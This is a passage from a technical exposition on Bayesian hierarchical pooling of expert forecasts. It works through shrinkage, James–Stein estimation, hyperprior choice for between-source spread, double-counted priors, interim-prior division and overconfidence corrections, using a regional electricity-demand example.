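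The separate posteriors for London and the Netherlands were poorly identified because very different combinations of $R_1$ and $R_2$ explained the data about equally well. After the revision, all four posteriors were much better identified, although each kept some of its original shape, such as how $R_1$ and $R_2$ varied together. This use of information from other sources, which statisticians call borrowing strength, can be especially useful when a posterior stretches along a ridge of combinations, because outside information about one parameter then rules out many values of the other.

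A narrower posterior is not necessarily more accurate, and no one knows the true reproductive numbers in the four places. The result also depends on the hyperprior, which Blomstedt and colleagues chose so that its average corresponds to a standard deviation between places of 2 for $R_1$ but only 0.1 for $R_2$. Four sources provide little information about the spread between places, so some of the agreement about $R_2$ may come from the assumption that it hardly varies.

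### James–Stein estimation

A classical result supports shrinkage without assuming that the quantities come from a population. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that estimating three or more quantities separately does not minimise their total squared error. In 1961 James and Stein produced an estimator whose mean squared error is lower than the ordinary estimate's, whatever the true values are (Efron and Morris, 1975, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*).

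One version shrinks toward the average of the estimates, $\bar m$, and needs at least four quantities. If every estimate has the same known variance $s^2$, it is

$$\hat\theta_j=\bar m+(1-\hat B)(m_j-\bar m),\qquad \hat B=\frac{(J-3)\,s^2}{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}.$$

This has the same form as the planner's formula, except that the shrinkage factor is estimated from the data. If the quantities come from a normal population, the average value of $\hat B$ is exactly $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$. If all five analysts had a standard deviation of 2, $\hat B$ would be 0.21, and E's forecast would move from 10 to 8.9. When the estimates are very close together, $\hat B$ can exceed one and move them past their average, so the "positive-part" version caps it at one.

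Efron and Morris apply this approach to the batting averages of 18 Major League players over their first 45 times at bat to predict how well the players will hit later. A player with a very high average has probably been both good and lucky, so moving extreme averages toward the group mean improves the predictions overall.

Stein's result holds even for unrelated quantities, such as growth in electricity demand, the weight of a whale and a batting average, so it is no evidence that a particular set of sources belongs together. When the quantities are unrelated, the improvement is usually tiny, because the estimates are far apart and $\hat B$ is close to zero. The result also assumes that the stated variances are right, but overconfident experts state variances that are too small.

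For the hierarchical model, *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which compares classification algorithms across many data sets, derives the gain directly. In the planner's notation, the average squared error over the population is

$$(1-B)^2s^2+B^2\tau^2,$$

which the factor $B=s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ reduces to $(1-B)s^2$. That is always less than the $s^2$ from leaving the estimate alone. Across the five regions, the expected squared errors of the original forecasts sum to 16, while those of the revised forecasts sum to 8.2, even after allowing for the uncertainty in $\mu$. Nearly three quarters of that gain comes from region E and most of the rest from region C. A, B and D gain little because their forecasts were already precise.

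The total can fall while the error for one region rises. If the planner knows $\mu$ and region $j$'s actual growth is $\theta_j$, the expected squared error after shrinkage is $(1-B_j)^2s_j^2+B_j^2(\theta_j-\mu)^2$. This exceeds the original $s_j^2$ when

$$|\theta_j-\mu|>\sqrt{s_j^2+2\tau^2}.$$

The threshold is 3.0 points for region A and 4.1 points for region E. So shrinkage makes region E's forecast worse, on average, only if the region's true growth is above about 8.2% or below zero. If the model is right, the chance of that is about 4%, compared with a 13% chance that shrinkage makes region A's forecast worse on average. Region E's grid manager may still object to a method that improves the national total but risks a shortage there.

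### When the outlier is right

Suppose a large aluminium smelter is about to open in region E, and analyst E has seen the connection agreement. Growth will be about 10%, but the revised forecast gives growth that high a probability of only about 1%, so the planner would probably build too little.

A normal population contributes to this mistake because it makes values far from the centre extremely improbable. The pull toward the consensus is a fixed fraction of a forecast's distance from it, so the pull grows without limit as the forecast becomes more extreme. With a t-distribution for the population, which Lindley recommended for experts' errors, the pull eventually weakens.

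One way to see why is to write the t-distribution as a normal distribution in which each region has its own spread:

$$\theta_j\sim N\!\left(\mu,\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_j}\right),\qquad \lambda_j\sim\text{Gamma}\!\left(\frac{\nu}{2},\frac{\nu}{2}\right).$$

Smaller values of the degrees of freedom $\nu$ give thicker tails. If region $j$'s forecast is precise but lies far from the rest, the most plausible explanation is that $\lambda_j$ is small, meaning that region $j$ is unusual. The model then lowers the shrinkage factor for that region alone.

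The table shows E's revised mean for four possible forecasts. For simplicity, it fixes $\mu$ at 4 and $\tau$ at 2, and the t-distribution has four degrees of freedom.

| Analyst E's forecast | Revised mean, normal population | Revised mean, t population |
|---|---|---|
| 10, standard deviation 3 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 16, standard deviation 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| 10, standard deviation 1 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 16, standard deviation 1 | 13.6 | 15.6 |

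When E is precise, moving the forecast from 10 to 16 doubles the pull of the normal population from 1.2 to 2.4 points but reduces that of the t population from 0.6 to 0.4.

The heavy tails add only 0.6 points for the forecast that E actually gave. Its standard deviation of 3 makes it too vague to show that region E is unusual, and ordinary growth remains a plausible explanation. The planner would do better to ask E for the reasoning behind the 10. Once the planner knows about the smelter, they should add it to the model as a predictor or leave region E out of the population.

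If E meant 1.6 but typed 16, the heavy tails of the t population would also leave the error almost unchanged, whereas the normal population would at least reduce it. Five forecasts are too few to show how thick the population's tails are, so the planner has to choose $\nu$ by judgement.

The planner can use a simple check to decide when to look more closely at a forecast. The other four forecasts predict growth of 3.45% for region E, and the difference between that prediction and E's forecast should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.32^2+3^2}=3.8$. The actual difference is 6.55, or 1.7 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large happens by chance about 8% of the time. If E's standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, the difference would be 2.6 standard deviations, which happens by chance about 1% of the time, and the planner would have good reason to call E's forecaster.

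### Repeated forecasts from a language model

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) applied the normal model to a system that uses a language model to forecast yes-or-no events. The language model searches the web and then gives a probability. Different runs can find different evidence, so the system makes five independent runs for each question and combines their probabilities.

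The model works with log-odds, $y=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For question $q$, the log-odds from $K$ runs vary around an unknown value $\theta_q$ with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and $\theta_q$ has a normal prior centred on $\mu_q$ with variance $\tau^2$. The combined forecast in log-odds is

$$(1-B_q)\,\bar y_q+B_q\,\mu_q,\qquad\text{where}\quad B_q=\frac{\sigma_q^2/K}{\sigma_q^2/K+\tau^2}$$

and $\bar y_q$ is the average log-odds of the runs.

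This is the planner's formula with $\sigma_q^2/K$, the variance of the runs' average, in place of $s_j^2$. The centre $\mu_q$ is the log-odds of a question-specific prior, not a value pooled from other sources. The prior is the prediction market's price if there is one, otherwise the base rate for questions of that kind, or 50% if neither exists.

Suppose the market price is 20%, the average log-odds of five runs corresponds to 70%, and $\tau$ is 1. If the runs have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the combined forecast is 62%. If they disagree more, with a standard deviation of 2, the combined forecast is 46%.

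An earlier version of Murphy's paper pulled every forecast toward 50%, and pulled harder when the runs disagreed more. On 113 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, this improved a logarithmic score by 1.6 points, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0. But it lowered the score on ForecastBench, a larger benchmark that mixes prediction-market questions with questions about data series. There, averaging five runs instead of using one raised the score from 50.5 to 54.2, and pulling the forecasts toward 50% brought it back down to 50.4. The whole loss came from the market questions, where 50% was a poor value to pull toward because only about 12% had the answer yes.

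The question-specific prior added nothing either, though it should have solved that problem. Murphy chose the amount of shrinkage by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tunes the setting on all the questions but one and applies it to the one left out. On ForecastBench this resulted in no shrinkage, which left a plain average of the log-odds.

Double counting may explain this. Murphy's system gives the language model the market price or the base rate before it starts searching, so the runs already reflect the prior. Pulling their average toward the same number would count it twice, just as the planner would count E's forecast twice by comparing it with a pool that included it.

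Repeated runs of one language model also fit the hierarchical model's assumptions less well than separate experts do. The formula treats agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy, but the runs share systematic errors. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) analyzes a related method that multiplies the distributions from repeated draws. It proves that if the draws share a fixed bias, adding more of them makes the pooled distribution ever narrower around the wrong value, and the probability that its intervals contain the truth tends to zero.

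*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested shrinkage across questions rather than across runs. It grouped related questions into clusters and used the positive-part James–Stein formula to pull each forecast toward its cluster's average. This did not meaningfully improve the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Questions about one subject need not have similar probabilities, since a cluster can contain both a near-certain event and a very unlikely one.

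## Setting the prior on how much the sources disagree

Most of the calculations so far used a between-source spread of $\tau=2$, but the planner does not know $\tau$, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| $\tau$ | Pooled mean | Standard deviation of $\mu$ | Revised mean for region E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 0.55 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 1.12 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 4.56 | 2.36 | 8.56 |

The spread $\tau$ affects both the weights in the pool and the shrinkage factor, so a wrong value distorts the pooled and individual estimates. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) suggests that overestimating $\tau$ is often less harmful than underestimating it, since it widens the intervals and shrinks the individual estimates less.

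### What five forecasts reveal about the spread

Five values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, even without forecast error. If the planner had exact growth rates for five regions, the 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times their sample standard deviation. With three regions it would run from 0.5 to 6.3 times, and with twenty from 0.8 to 1.5 times.

A common moment estimate, which meta-analysts call the DerSimonian–Laird estimate, starts from complete pooling. It measures how far each forecast lies from the pooled mean of 3.60, in units of its own standard deviation, and adds up the squares:

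$$Q=\sum_j\frac{(m_j-3.60)^2}{s_j^2}=2.57+0.36+0.04+1.95+4.55=9.47.$$

If all regions grew at the same rate, $Q$ would average $J-1=4$. Real differences between regions raise that average by $C\tau^2$, where, with $a_j=1/s_j^2$,

$$C=\sum_j a_j-\frac{\sum_j a_j^2}{\sum_j a_j}=3.36-\frac{3.07}{3.36}=2.45.$$

The estimate is therefore $\hat\tau^2=(9.47-4)/2.45=2.24$, or $\hat\tau=1.5$. Nearly half of $Q$ comes from region E, and leaving E out lowers $\hat\tau$ to 0.9. A cruder but also reasonable estimate from the same five forecasts subtracts the average stated variance, 3.2, from the sample variance of the means, 9.7, and gives $\hat\tau=2.5$.

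### One value of τ or many

The quickest approach is to insert $\hat\tau=1.5$ into the formulas as if it were known. The pooled mean is then 3.93 with a standard deviation of 0.92.

This can go badly wrong when $Q$ is below $J-1$, because the formula then gives a negative variance, which software replaces with zero. If the analysts had all stated standard deviations twice as large, $Q$ would be 2.4 and $\hat\tau$ would be zero. Every region would get the same revised forecast, 3.60 with a standard deviation of 1.09, although the data would hardly have ruled out a spread of two or three points. Zero estimates are common with few sources. If every source has the same standard deviation and $\tau$ equals it, the estimate is zero 39% of the time with three sources, 26% with five and 4% with twenty.

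*A Hierarchical Model for the Ages of Galactic Halo White Dwarfs* (2017) describes the same problem for groups of stars, where an estimate of zero for $\tau$ would make all their estimated ages identical. It avoids this by finding the most probable value of $\log\tau$ instead of $\tau$. This multiplies the density being maximised by $\tau$, so the maximum can no longer be at zero.

Averaging over $\tau$ avoids relying on a single value. With a flat prior on $\mu$ and a hyperprior $p(\tau)$, the posterior for the spread is

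$$p(\tau\mid\text{forecasts})\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)^{-1/2}\prod_j w_j^{1/2}\;\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j w_j(m_j-\hat\mu)^2\Big),$$

where $w_j=1/(s_j^2+\tau^2)$, and both $w_j$ and $\hat\mu$ change with $\tau$. The exponential penalises small values of $\tau$, under which the forecasts would be surprisingly far apart. The other terms penalise large values, under which they would be surprisingly close together.

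Without the hyperprior, this expression is the likelihood of $\tau$. For the planner it peaks near $\tau=1.4$, but $\tau=0$ has 52% of the peak's likelihood and $\tau=3$ has 57%. The planner computes the pooled belief at each value of $\tau$ and averages the results, weighted by the posterior of $\tau$. The variance of $\mu$ is the average of the variances at each $\tau$, plus the variance of the pooled means. A half-normal hyperprior of scale 2 (the right half of a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation 2) gives $\mu$ a mean of 3.91 and a standard deviation of 1.03. This standard deviation is only slightly larger than the one from $\hat\tau=1.5$, but almost twice the one from $\hat\tau=0$.

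### Four hyperpriors

For years the usual "noninformative" choice was an inverse-gamma distribution on $\tau^2$ with both parameters set to a tiny number $\varepsilon$, such as 0.001. It made computation convenient. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, objected that the results depend on $\varepsilon$. The likelihood stays above zero at $\tau=0$, so the data can never rule that value out, and this prior puts more and more probability near zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For the planner's five forecasts, the posterior probability that $\tau$ is below 0.5 is 44% with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 64% with $\varepsilon=0.000001$.

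Gelman's example was a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, in eight schools. The data supported values of up to about 20 points for the spread of the schools' effects. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1 confined the posterior for that spread mostly to values between 0.5 and 5.

Gelman recommended starting with a uniform prior on $\tau$ itself, and using a half-Cauchy prior when there are fewer than about five groups. The half-Cauchy has a much thicker tail than the half-normal. With a scale of 2, the half-Cauchy puts 5% of its probability above 25, while the half-normal puts 5% above 3.9.

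The table shows the posterior median of $\tau$, with the posterior 95th percentile in brackets. The three-source column uses only A, B and D. The twenty-source column supposes that each of the five forecasts came from four different regions.

| Hyperprior | 3 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse gamma, $\varepsilon=0.001$ | 0.6 (4.1) | 0.7 (3.6) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Uniform on $\tau$ | 2.6 (30) | 2.1 (7.5) | 1.1 (2.1) |
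| Half-normal, scale 2 | 1.2 (3.2) | 1.3 (3.2) | 1.0 (1.9) |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 2 | 1.2 (4.2) | 1.3 (3.9) | 1.0 (1.9) |

With twenty sources, the last three hyperpriors give nearly the same results, but the inverse gamma still pulls $\tau$ toward zero. With three sources, the uniform prior leaves a 5% chance that regional growth rates have a standard deviation above 30 percentage points, which no planner would believe. This happens because, for large $\tau$, the likelihood falls only in proportion to $\tau^{-(J-1)}$, where $J$ is the number of sources. With two sources it falls as $1/\tau$, and the area under that tail is infinite, so a uniform prior gives no usable posterior. With three or four sources the posterior exists, but the variance of $\mu$ is infinite.

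Gelman found the same long tail when he kept only three of the eight schools, and a half-Cauchy prior with scale 25 removed most of it. A 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favoured a half-normal with scale 1. That prior suits quantities on a standardised scale, but it would be a strong assumption about growth in percentage points.

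Some evidence favors the inverse gamma prior. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), its intervals were shorter than those from half-t priors, a family that includes the half-Cauchy, and generally contained the truth about as often. But it usually gave more biased estimates of the standard deviation.

### Choosing the scale

For three sources, the half-normal prior has a median of 1.3 and the posterior a median of 1.2, so the data add almost nothing. Röver and colleagues found posteriors close to the prior in several of their seven medical examples, which each had two to five studies. They conclude that the shape of the prior matters less than where most of its probability lies, so the planner should focus on choosing the scale.

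The scale is easier to judge by what it implies for the regions. If $\tau$ is 2, about 95% of regions lie within 3.9 points of the centre, and the median gap between two randomly chosen regions is 1.9 points. Under a half-normal prior with scale 2, a $\tau$ of 2 is plausible and a $\tau$ above 4 is unlikely. Past growth records for the regions would be a better basis for choosing the scale. If the analysts are all forecasting one national figure, the planner needs past differences between forecasters instead.

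Röver and colleagues used outside knowledge to set this prior for four trials of whether exercise shortens respiratory infections. Antibiotics shorten them by about a day, so a standard deviation of more than one day between the trials' effects seemed implausible. They chose a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which puts about 95% of its probability below one day.

The scale of the prior on disagreement can change a study's conclusion. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) compares the effects of iron treatment in women and men with heart failure, using a ratio where 1 means no difference. For the four largest trials, a half-normal prior with scale 1.0 gave a ratio of 1.32 with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.94. With scale 0.1, the ratio was 1.34 and the interval was 1.07 to 1.67, which excludes 1. The scale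 matters less when there are more studies. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), reducing the scale from 100 to 0.1 narrowed the interval for the overall effect by 18.4% with 9 trials and by 5.4% with 54.

### Settings for expert panels

For quantities with a continuous range, Wilson and colleagues used inverse-gamma priors with both parameters equal to 2 for the variances within and between groups of experts. Gelman's objection about $\varepsilon$ does not apply because these parameters are not tiny, but the prior still assumes that experts disagree noticeably. On the log-odds scale of their model, it puts 95% of its probability on standard deviations between 0.6 and 2.9, and only 0.3% below 0.5. The planner's five medians, converted to that scale using a uniform prior from 0 to 16, have a standard deviation of 0.9, so the assumption would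 do little harm here. It would matter more for a panel whose members nearly agreed.

Hartley and French, by contrast, used a very wide prior. They rescaled each question's answers to run from 0 to 1 and gave the standard deviations of the medians normal priors cut off at zero, with the spread parameter set to 1000. Even if that number is a variance, the prior's scale is about 32. No distribution between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5, so at least 98% of the prior probability is on impossible values, and the prior is practically uniform over the possible ones. The Arkansas panel had only three groups, so the between-group spread has the same long tail as in the three-school example. This tail may be part of the reason their pooled distributions are wide, along with the correction for overconfidence.

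Hartley and French used gamma distributions with both parameters equal to 1.5 for the ratios between experts' precisions. They avoided very small parameters because Gelman had warned about probability concentrating near zero.

### The decision maker's own prior on the consensus

The planner also needs a prior on $\mu$. Hartley and French distinguish two situations. The goal of many public studies is to determine what a rational scientist would believe after hearing the experts, so all the relevant knowledge should come from the experts and the prior should be nearly flat. In other studies, often in private companies, a particular person must make the decision and already has views about the quantity. The analyst should then elicit that person's prior instead of inventing one. Hartley and French say this can be difficult but makes the decision maker more likely to use the results.

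An elicited prior on $\mu$ has more influence when the sources disagree more. The normal prior from the earlier calculation, centred on 3% with a standard deviation of 2, has 7% of the weight in the pooled mean if $\tau$ is 0, 24% if it is 2, and 58% if it is 5. A seemingly cautious hyperprior that allows very large values of $\tau$ can therefore make the pooled mean depend heavily on the prior on $\mu$.

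The same effect explains why the answer to the pump example stayed near the decision maker's prior when Wilson and colleagues made $n_W$ and $n_B$ small. Small values mean large disagreement, so two groups of experts give little information about the underlying probability. The priors agree closely at large values because choosing those values assumes in advance that the experts cluster tightly around the true probability, so their agreement does not show that the answer is right.

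### A sensitivity check

The planner can test the result in five steps:

1. Before looking at the forecasts, choose a main hyperprior for $\tau$ and write down the range of regional differences it implies.
2. Repeat the analysis with its scale halved and doubled.
3. Replace the half-normal with a half-Cauchy of the same scale, to see whether a thicker tail matters.
4. If the prior on $\mu$ is not flat, repeat the analysis with a flat one.
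5. Leave out the source that contributes most to $Q$.

The second step gives these results for a half-normal hyperprior and a flat prior on $\mu$:

| Scale | Pooled mean (standard deviation) | Revised mean for region E | Probability that region E grows by more than 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 (0.78) | 4.4 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.91 (1.03) | 5.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 4.03 (1.31) | 5.7 | 16% |

The half-Cauchy with scale 2 gives a pooled mean of 3.93 with a standard deviation of 1.14, and a revised mean of 5.2 for region E. Typical growth is therefore about 4% under any of these settings, and a national budget could rely on that figure. The choice of setting matters more for sizing region E's substation, because the probability of growth there exceeding 8% changes eightfold.

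The planner should report the main hyperprior and the reason for its scale, the posterior for $\tau$ beside the prior, and the range of answers for each quantity that affects a decision. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for documenting priors, includes the full posterior for $\tau$ in its reports so that reviewers can see how much variation between trials the analysis assumed. Röver and colleagues warn against running many alternative analyses by default, because they can lead to conflicting conclusions. For a planner who is unsure about the scale, Röver and colleagues suggest a single prior that expresses that uncertainty, such as a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution.

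## Checking how each input distribution was formed

The sensitivity check varies only the priors that the planner chose. Each analyst also made choices before sending a forecast, and the update rule of Blomstedt and colleagues accepts the result as it stands. A source that works by Bayes' rule reports a density with two factors:

$$\pi_j(\theta_j)\;\propto\;L_j(\theta_j)\,u_j(\theta_j).$$

Here $L_j$ is the likelihood, which represents the evidence in the source's own data, and $u_j$ is the interim prior, the belief the source started from. An ordinary meta-analysis uses only $L_j$. Blomstedt and colleagues' rule uses the whole of $\pi_j$ instead, which they justify by assuming, "by construction", that the report is itself the likelihood.

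They call themselves "agnostic" about how the inputs arose, so they allow a purely subjective belief alongside the posterior from a large study. The formula accepts any density, but the answer is trustworthy only if nobody else has already counted the interim prior and the stated width matches the source's actual errors. Their test with 12 time series could not expose a problem with the prior, because every analysis started from a uniform prior over the permitted triangle, which leaves the shape of the likelihood unchanged there.

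### The same prior counted five times

Suppose five new analysts forecast one national growth rate. Each starts from the same government projection that demand will stay flat, treated as a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Each then surveys a separate group of customers and gets an estimate of 4, with the same standard deviation. The projection and the survey each have a precision of 0.25, so each analyst's report has a precision of 0.5. Its mean is $(0.25\times0+0.25\times4)/0.5=2$ and its variance is 2.

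The planner receives five identical reports and pools them with no between-source spread and a flat prior on $\varphi$. The precisions add up to 2.5, which gives

$$\text{mean}=\frac{5\times0.5\times2}{2.5}=2.00,\qquad\text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2.5}}=0.63.$$

Someone who had seen the projection and all five surveys would count the projection once. The total precision would be $0.25+5\times0.25=1.5$, and

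$$\text{mean}=\frac{0.25\times0+5\times0.25\times4}{1.5}=3.33,\qquad\text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.5}}=0.82.$$

Half of the precision of 2.5 comes from the surveys and half from five copies of the projection, which is why the first answer lands midway between 0 and 4. Extra analysts do not help, because each one brings another copy:

| Number of analysts | Reports pooled as they stand: mean (standard deviation) | Projection counted once: mean (standard deviation) |
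|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 (1.41) | 2.00 (1.41) |
| 5 | 2.00 (0.63) | 3.33 (0.82) |
| 50 | 2.00 (0.20) | 3.92 (0.28) |

With 50 analysts, the planner would be almost certain of a figure half as large as the one every survey found. A planner who has also read the projection and uses it as the hyperprior counts it one more time, which lowers the mean to 1.82 with five analysts.

Allowing for between-source spread does not remove the error. If the five analysts had surveyed separate regions and $\tau$ were 2, pooling their reports unchanged would give a consensus of 2.00 with a standard deviation of 1.10, while pooling only the surveys would give 4.00 with a standard deviation of 1.26.

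The estimate of $\tau$ is also too low. Suppose the regions' growth rates have a standard deviation of 2. The survey results then have a variance of $4+4=8$ across regions. Each analyst averages their survey result with the same projection, which halves the differences between regions, so the stated means have a variance of only 2. The planner subtracts the stated variance of each report, also 2, and on average gets zero for the variance between regions. The planner would then pull the regions' estimates together a second time, after the analysts had already done so.

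### Dividing by the interim prior

Astronomers meet this problem constantly, because they analyse one object at a time with a standard prior and only later ask what the whole population looks like. Their repair follows from the first formula in this section. If the report is proportional to $L_j u_j$, then dividing it by $u_j$ recovers the likelihood. The update rule becomes

$$q^*(\varphi)\;\propto\;q(\varphi)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\int p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)\,\frac{\pi_j(\theta_j)}{u_j(\theta_j)}\,d\theta_j\;\approx\;q(\varphi)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_{k=1}^{K_j}\frac{p(\theta_{jk}\mid\varphi)}{u_j(\theta_{jk})},$$

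where $\theta_{jk}$ is the $k$-th of $K_j$ samples from source $j$'s distribution. The computation takes four steps:

1. Collect samples from each source, together with the formula for its interim prior.
2. Pick a candidate value of $\varphi$. For every sample, divide its density under the population by its density under the interim prior.
3. Average these ratios within each source.
4. Multiply the averages together, multiply by the hyperprior, and repeat for other values of $\varphi$.

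With normal densities, the planner can do the division by hand because precisions subtract. Dividing a report with precision 0.5 and mean 2 by a prior with precision 0.25 and mean 0 leaves the survey result, which has precision 0.25 and mean $0.5\times2/0.25=4$. The planner can then put the projection back once, as the hyperprior on $\varphi$, and get a mean of 3.33 with a standard deviation of 0.82.

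Chemaly, Sola and colleagues (2026) used this method on 32 stellar streams in *Constraints on the population level distribution of nearby Dark Matter halo shapes*. A stream is a trail of stars that a large galaxy has pulled out of a small one, and its curve depends on the shape of the dark matter around the large galaxy. The paper described that shape with one number, which is 1 for a sphere, less than 1 for a flattened halo and more than 1 for an elongated one. Fitting a single stream could take up to a day on a 44-core computer, so refitting all of them for every candidate population was impractical. Reusing the samples from the original fits meant the second stage needed little computation. The interim prior was uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, so dividing by it only removed a constant.

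Seventeen streams whose tracks the model fitted well gave a population mean of 0.72, with an uncertainty of about ±0.15. The other fifteen gave 0.97. Chemaly and colleagues do not conclude that those fifteen galaxies have nearly spherical haloes. The fits were so loose that the data barely constrained shape. Because dividing by a prior removes its influence only where the data are informative, the estimate moved back towards the middle of the range that the priors allowed.

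*Population-informed priors in gravitational-wave astronomy*, by Moore and Gerosa (2021), gives the same formula for collisions between black holes. The standard analysis of one collision uses a prior that is uniform in the masses and favours no direction of spin, and the division swaps this prior for the population being tested. The swap also applies when revising a single source:

$$\pi_j^*(\theta_j)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_j(\theta_j)}{u_j(\theta_j)}\int p(\theta_j\mid\varphi)\,q^*_{-j}(\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

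The integral leaves out source $j$, as in the planner's revision of region E. Moore and Gerosa found that wrongly including it made little difference in the catalogue of collisions available in 2021, and they expect the error to shrink further as catalogues grow.

Their version also corrects for the catalogue being a biased sample of the population, since detectors pick up some collisions more easily than others. For each candidate population, they compute the fraction of events the detectors would have caught and divide by that fraction once per event. The planner would need a similar correction if consulting firms published a regional forecast only when it showed unusually fast growth.

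### When the division fails

The samples can only cover values that the interim prior allowed. Suppose an analyst has no data and uses software that treats all growth rates between 0 and 5% as equally likely and excludes all others. This source should have no effect on the consensus. But with $\tau=2$, a population centred on 2.5% has 79% of its probability inside that range, while one centred on 8% has only 7%. The software's range alone therefore makes the formula favour 2.5% over 8% by about twelve to one.

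Chemaly and colleagues avoid this by confining the population to the interim range as well and rescaling it to have an area of one. This removes the twelve-to-one preference but rules out all values beyond the range by assumption. A wide interim prior is safer but can make estimates less precise. In *Lens Modeling of STRIDES Strongly Lensed Quasars using Neural Posterior Estimation* (2024), Erickson, Wagner-Carena and colleagues trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated images of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a quasar behind them. They drew the simulated galaxies from the interim prior, whose range had to include any configuration that might turn up in a real image. Precision falls as the range widens because fewer examples resemble any one real galaxy, so they ran further rounds of training on more relevant examples. They also tested the method on simulated galaxies deliberately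 shifted away from the prior.

Even an interim prior that covers everything can leave too few useful samples. With 4,000 samples from one of the five identical reports (mean 2, variance 2) and $\tau=2$, the ratios are all equal for a population centred on 0, so every sample counts equally. For a population centred on 4, the weighted samples are worth about 540 unweighted ones. That falls to 44 for a population centred on 6, and to about one at 8, where a single extreme sample dominates the average. If the other sources move the consensus toward 8, this source's contribution is mostly noise, and the planner should ask for a new run with a wider interim prior.

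Nobody can look up a human expert's interim prior in a computer program, but the planner can ask the expert for one distribution before handing out the briefing data and another afterwards. If the later distribution is wider, subtracting the earlier precision from the later one gives a negative number, and dividing the later distribution by the earlier one is meaningless. This probably means that the expert didn't use the stated prior, or that the data surprised the expert and made them doubt that prior.

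### Priors worth keeping

Blomstedt and colleagues leave priors inside the inputs because models of complicated biological systems can have so many parameters that the data cannot determine all of them. The posterior for some parameters then comes mainly from the prior. If that prior came from a specialist's careful judgement, dividing it out would discard most of the study's information about those parameters. Blomstedt and colleagues cite work on Baltic salmon as an example of research that relies on informative priors.

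Some cancer immunotherapies take months to start working, so early results can look the same in both arms of a trial even when the drug is effective. In *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the probability that the drug works, the length of the delay and the size of the benefit after it. They use the answers to decide whether to stop a trial early. If most patients have not yet reached the end of the delay, the trial's data contain almost no information about the benefit. A meta-analyst who divided the trial's posterior by its prior at that point would get a nearly flat result and lose the experts' judgments, which were the only real knowledge about the benefit.

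The question for the planner is therefore who else holds the knowledge in the prior. Returning to the five surveys, suppose the fifth analyst also has a confidential list of new factory connections, which on its own suggests growth of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. This analyst combines the projection, the list and the survey, and reports a mean of 3.33 with a standard deviation of 1.15. The planner has three options:

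| Treatment of the five reports | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool them as they stand | 2.36 | 0.60 |
| Divide each by everything its analyst believed before the survey, then count the projection once | 3.33 | 0.82 |
| Divide each by the projection only, then count the projection once | 3.71 | 0.76 |

The last row is right because it uses each piece of evidence exactly once. Full division loses the list of factories, so the planner should divide only by the part of the prior that several sources share. When the planner cannot separate the shared part from the private part, it helps to calculate both with and without division and see whether the decision changes. Division doesn't correct for data that several sources share, which need a different treatment.

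### Intervals that are too narrow

Even a source with a flat prior can report a distribution that is too narrow. Clemen and Lichtendahl proposed correcting this with inflation factors, which Hartley and French build into their hierarchical model. For an expert with lower quantile $L$, median $M$ and upper quantile $U$, the corrected quantiles are

$$L^*=M-\alpha_l\,(M-L),\qquad U^*=M+\alpha_u\,(U-M).$$

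A factor above 1 means the expert was overconfident on that side. With $\alpha_l=2$ and $\alpha_u=3$, analyst A's 90% interval of 0.36 to 3.64 would become −1.3 to 6.9.

The analyst estimates the factors from calibration questions, treating each known answer as a random draw from the expert's corrected distribution. Factors that make the answers more plausible become more probable. Suppose, in a simplified version with normal distributions and a single factor, that an expert answers ten questions, and the errors, measured in the expert's own stated standard deviations, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.4 and 4.1. The expert's 90% intervals reach 1.64 standard deviations either way, so they miss five of the ten answers. The best-fitting factor is the square root of the average squared error, which is 2.2. The widened intervals reach 3.7 of the original standard deviations and miss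 one answer in ten, the rate expected of 90% intervals.

With ten questions, this factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.9. Separate factors for the two sides are even less certain, because only answers above the median help estimate $\alpha_u$. Hartley and French therefore use a hierarchical model, which estimates each expert's factors partly from the answers of others in the same group. Its broad prior assumes that experts are probably well calibrated.

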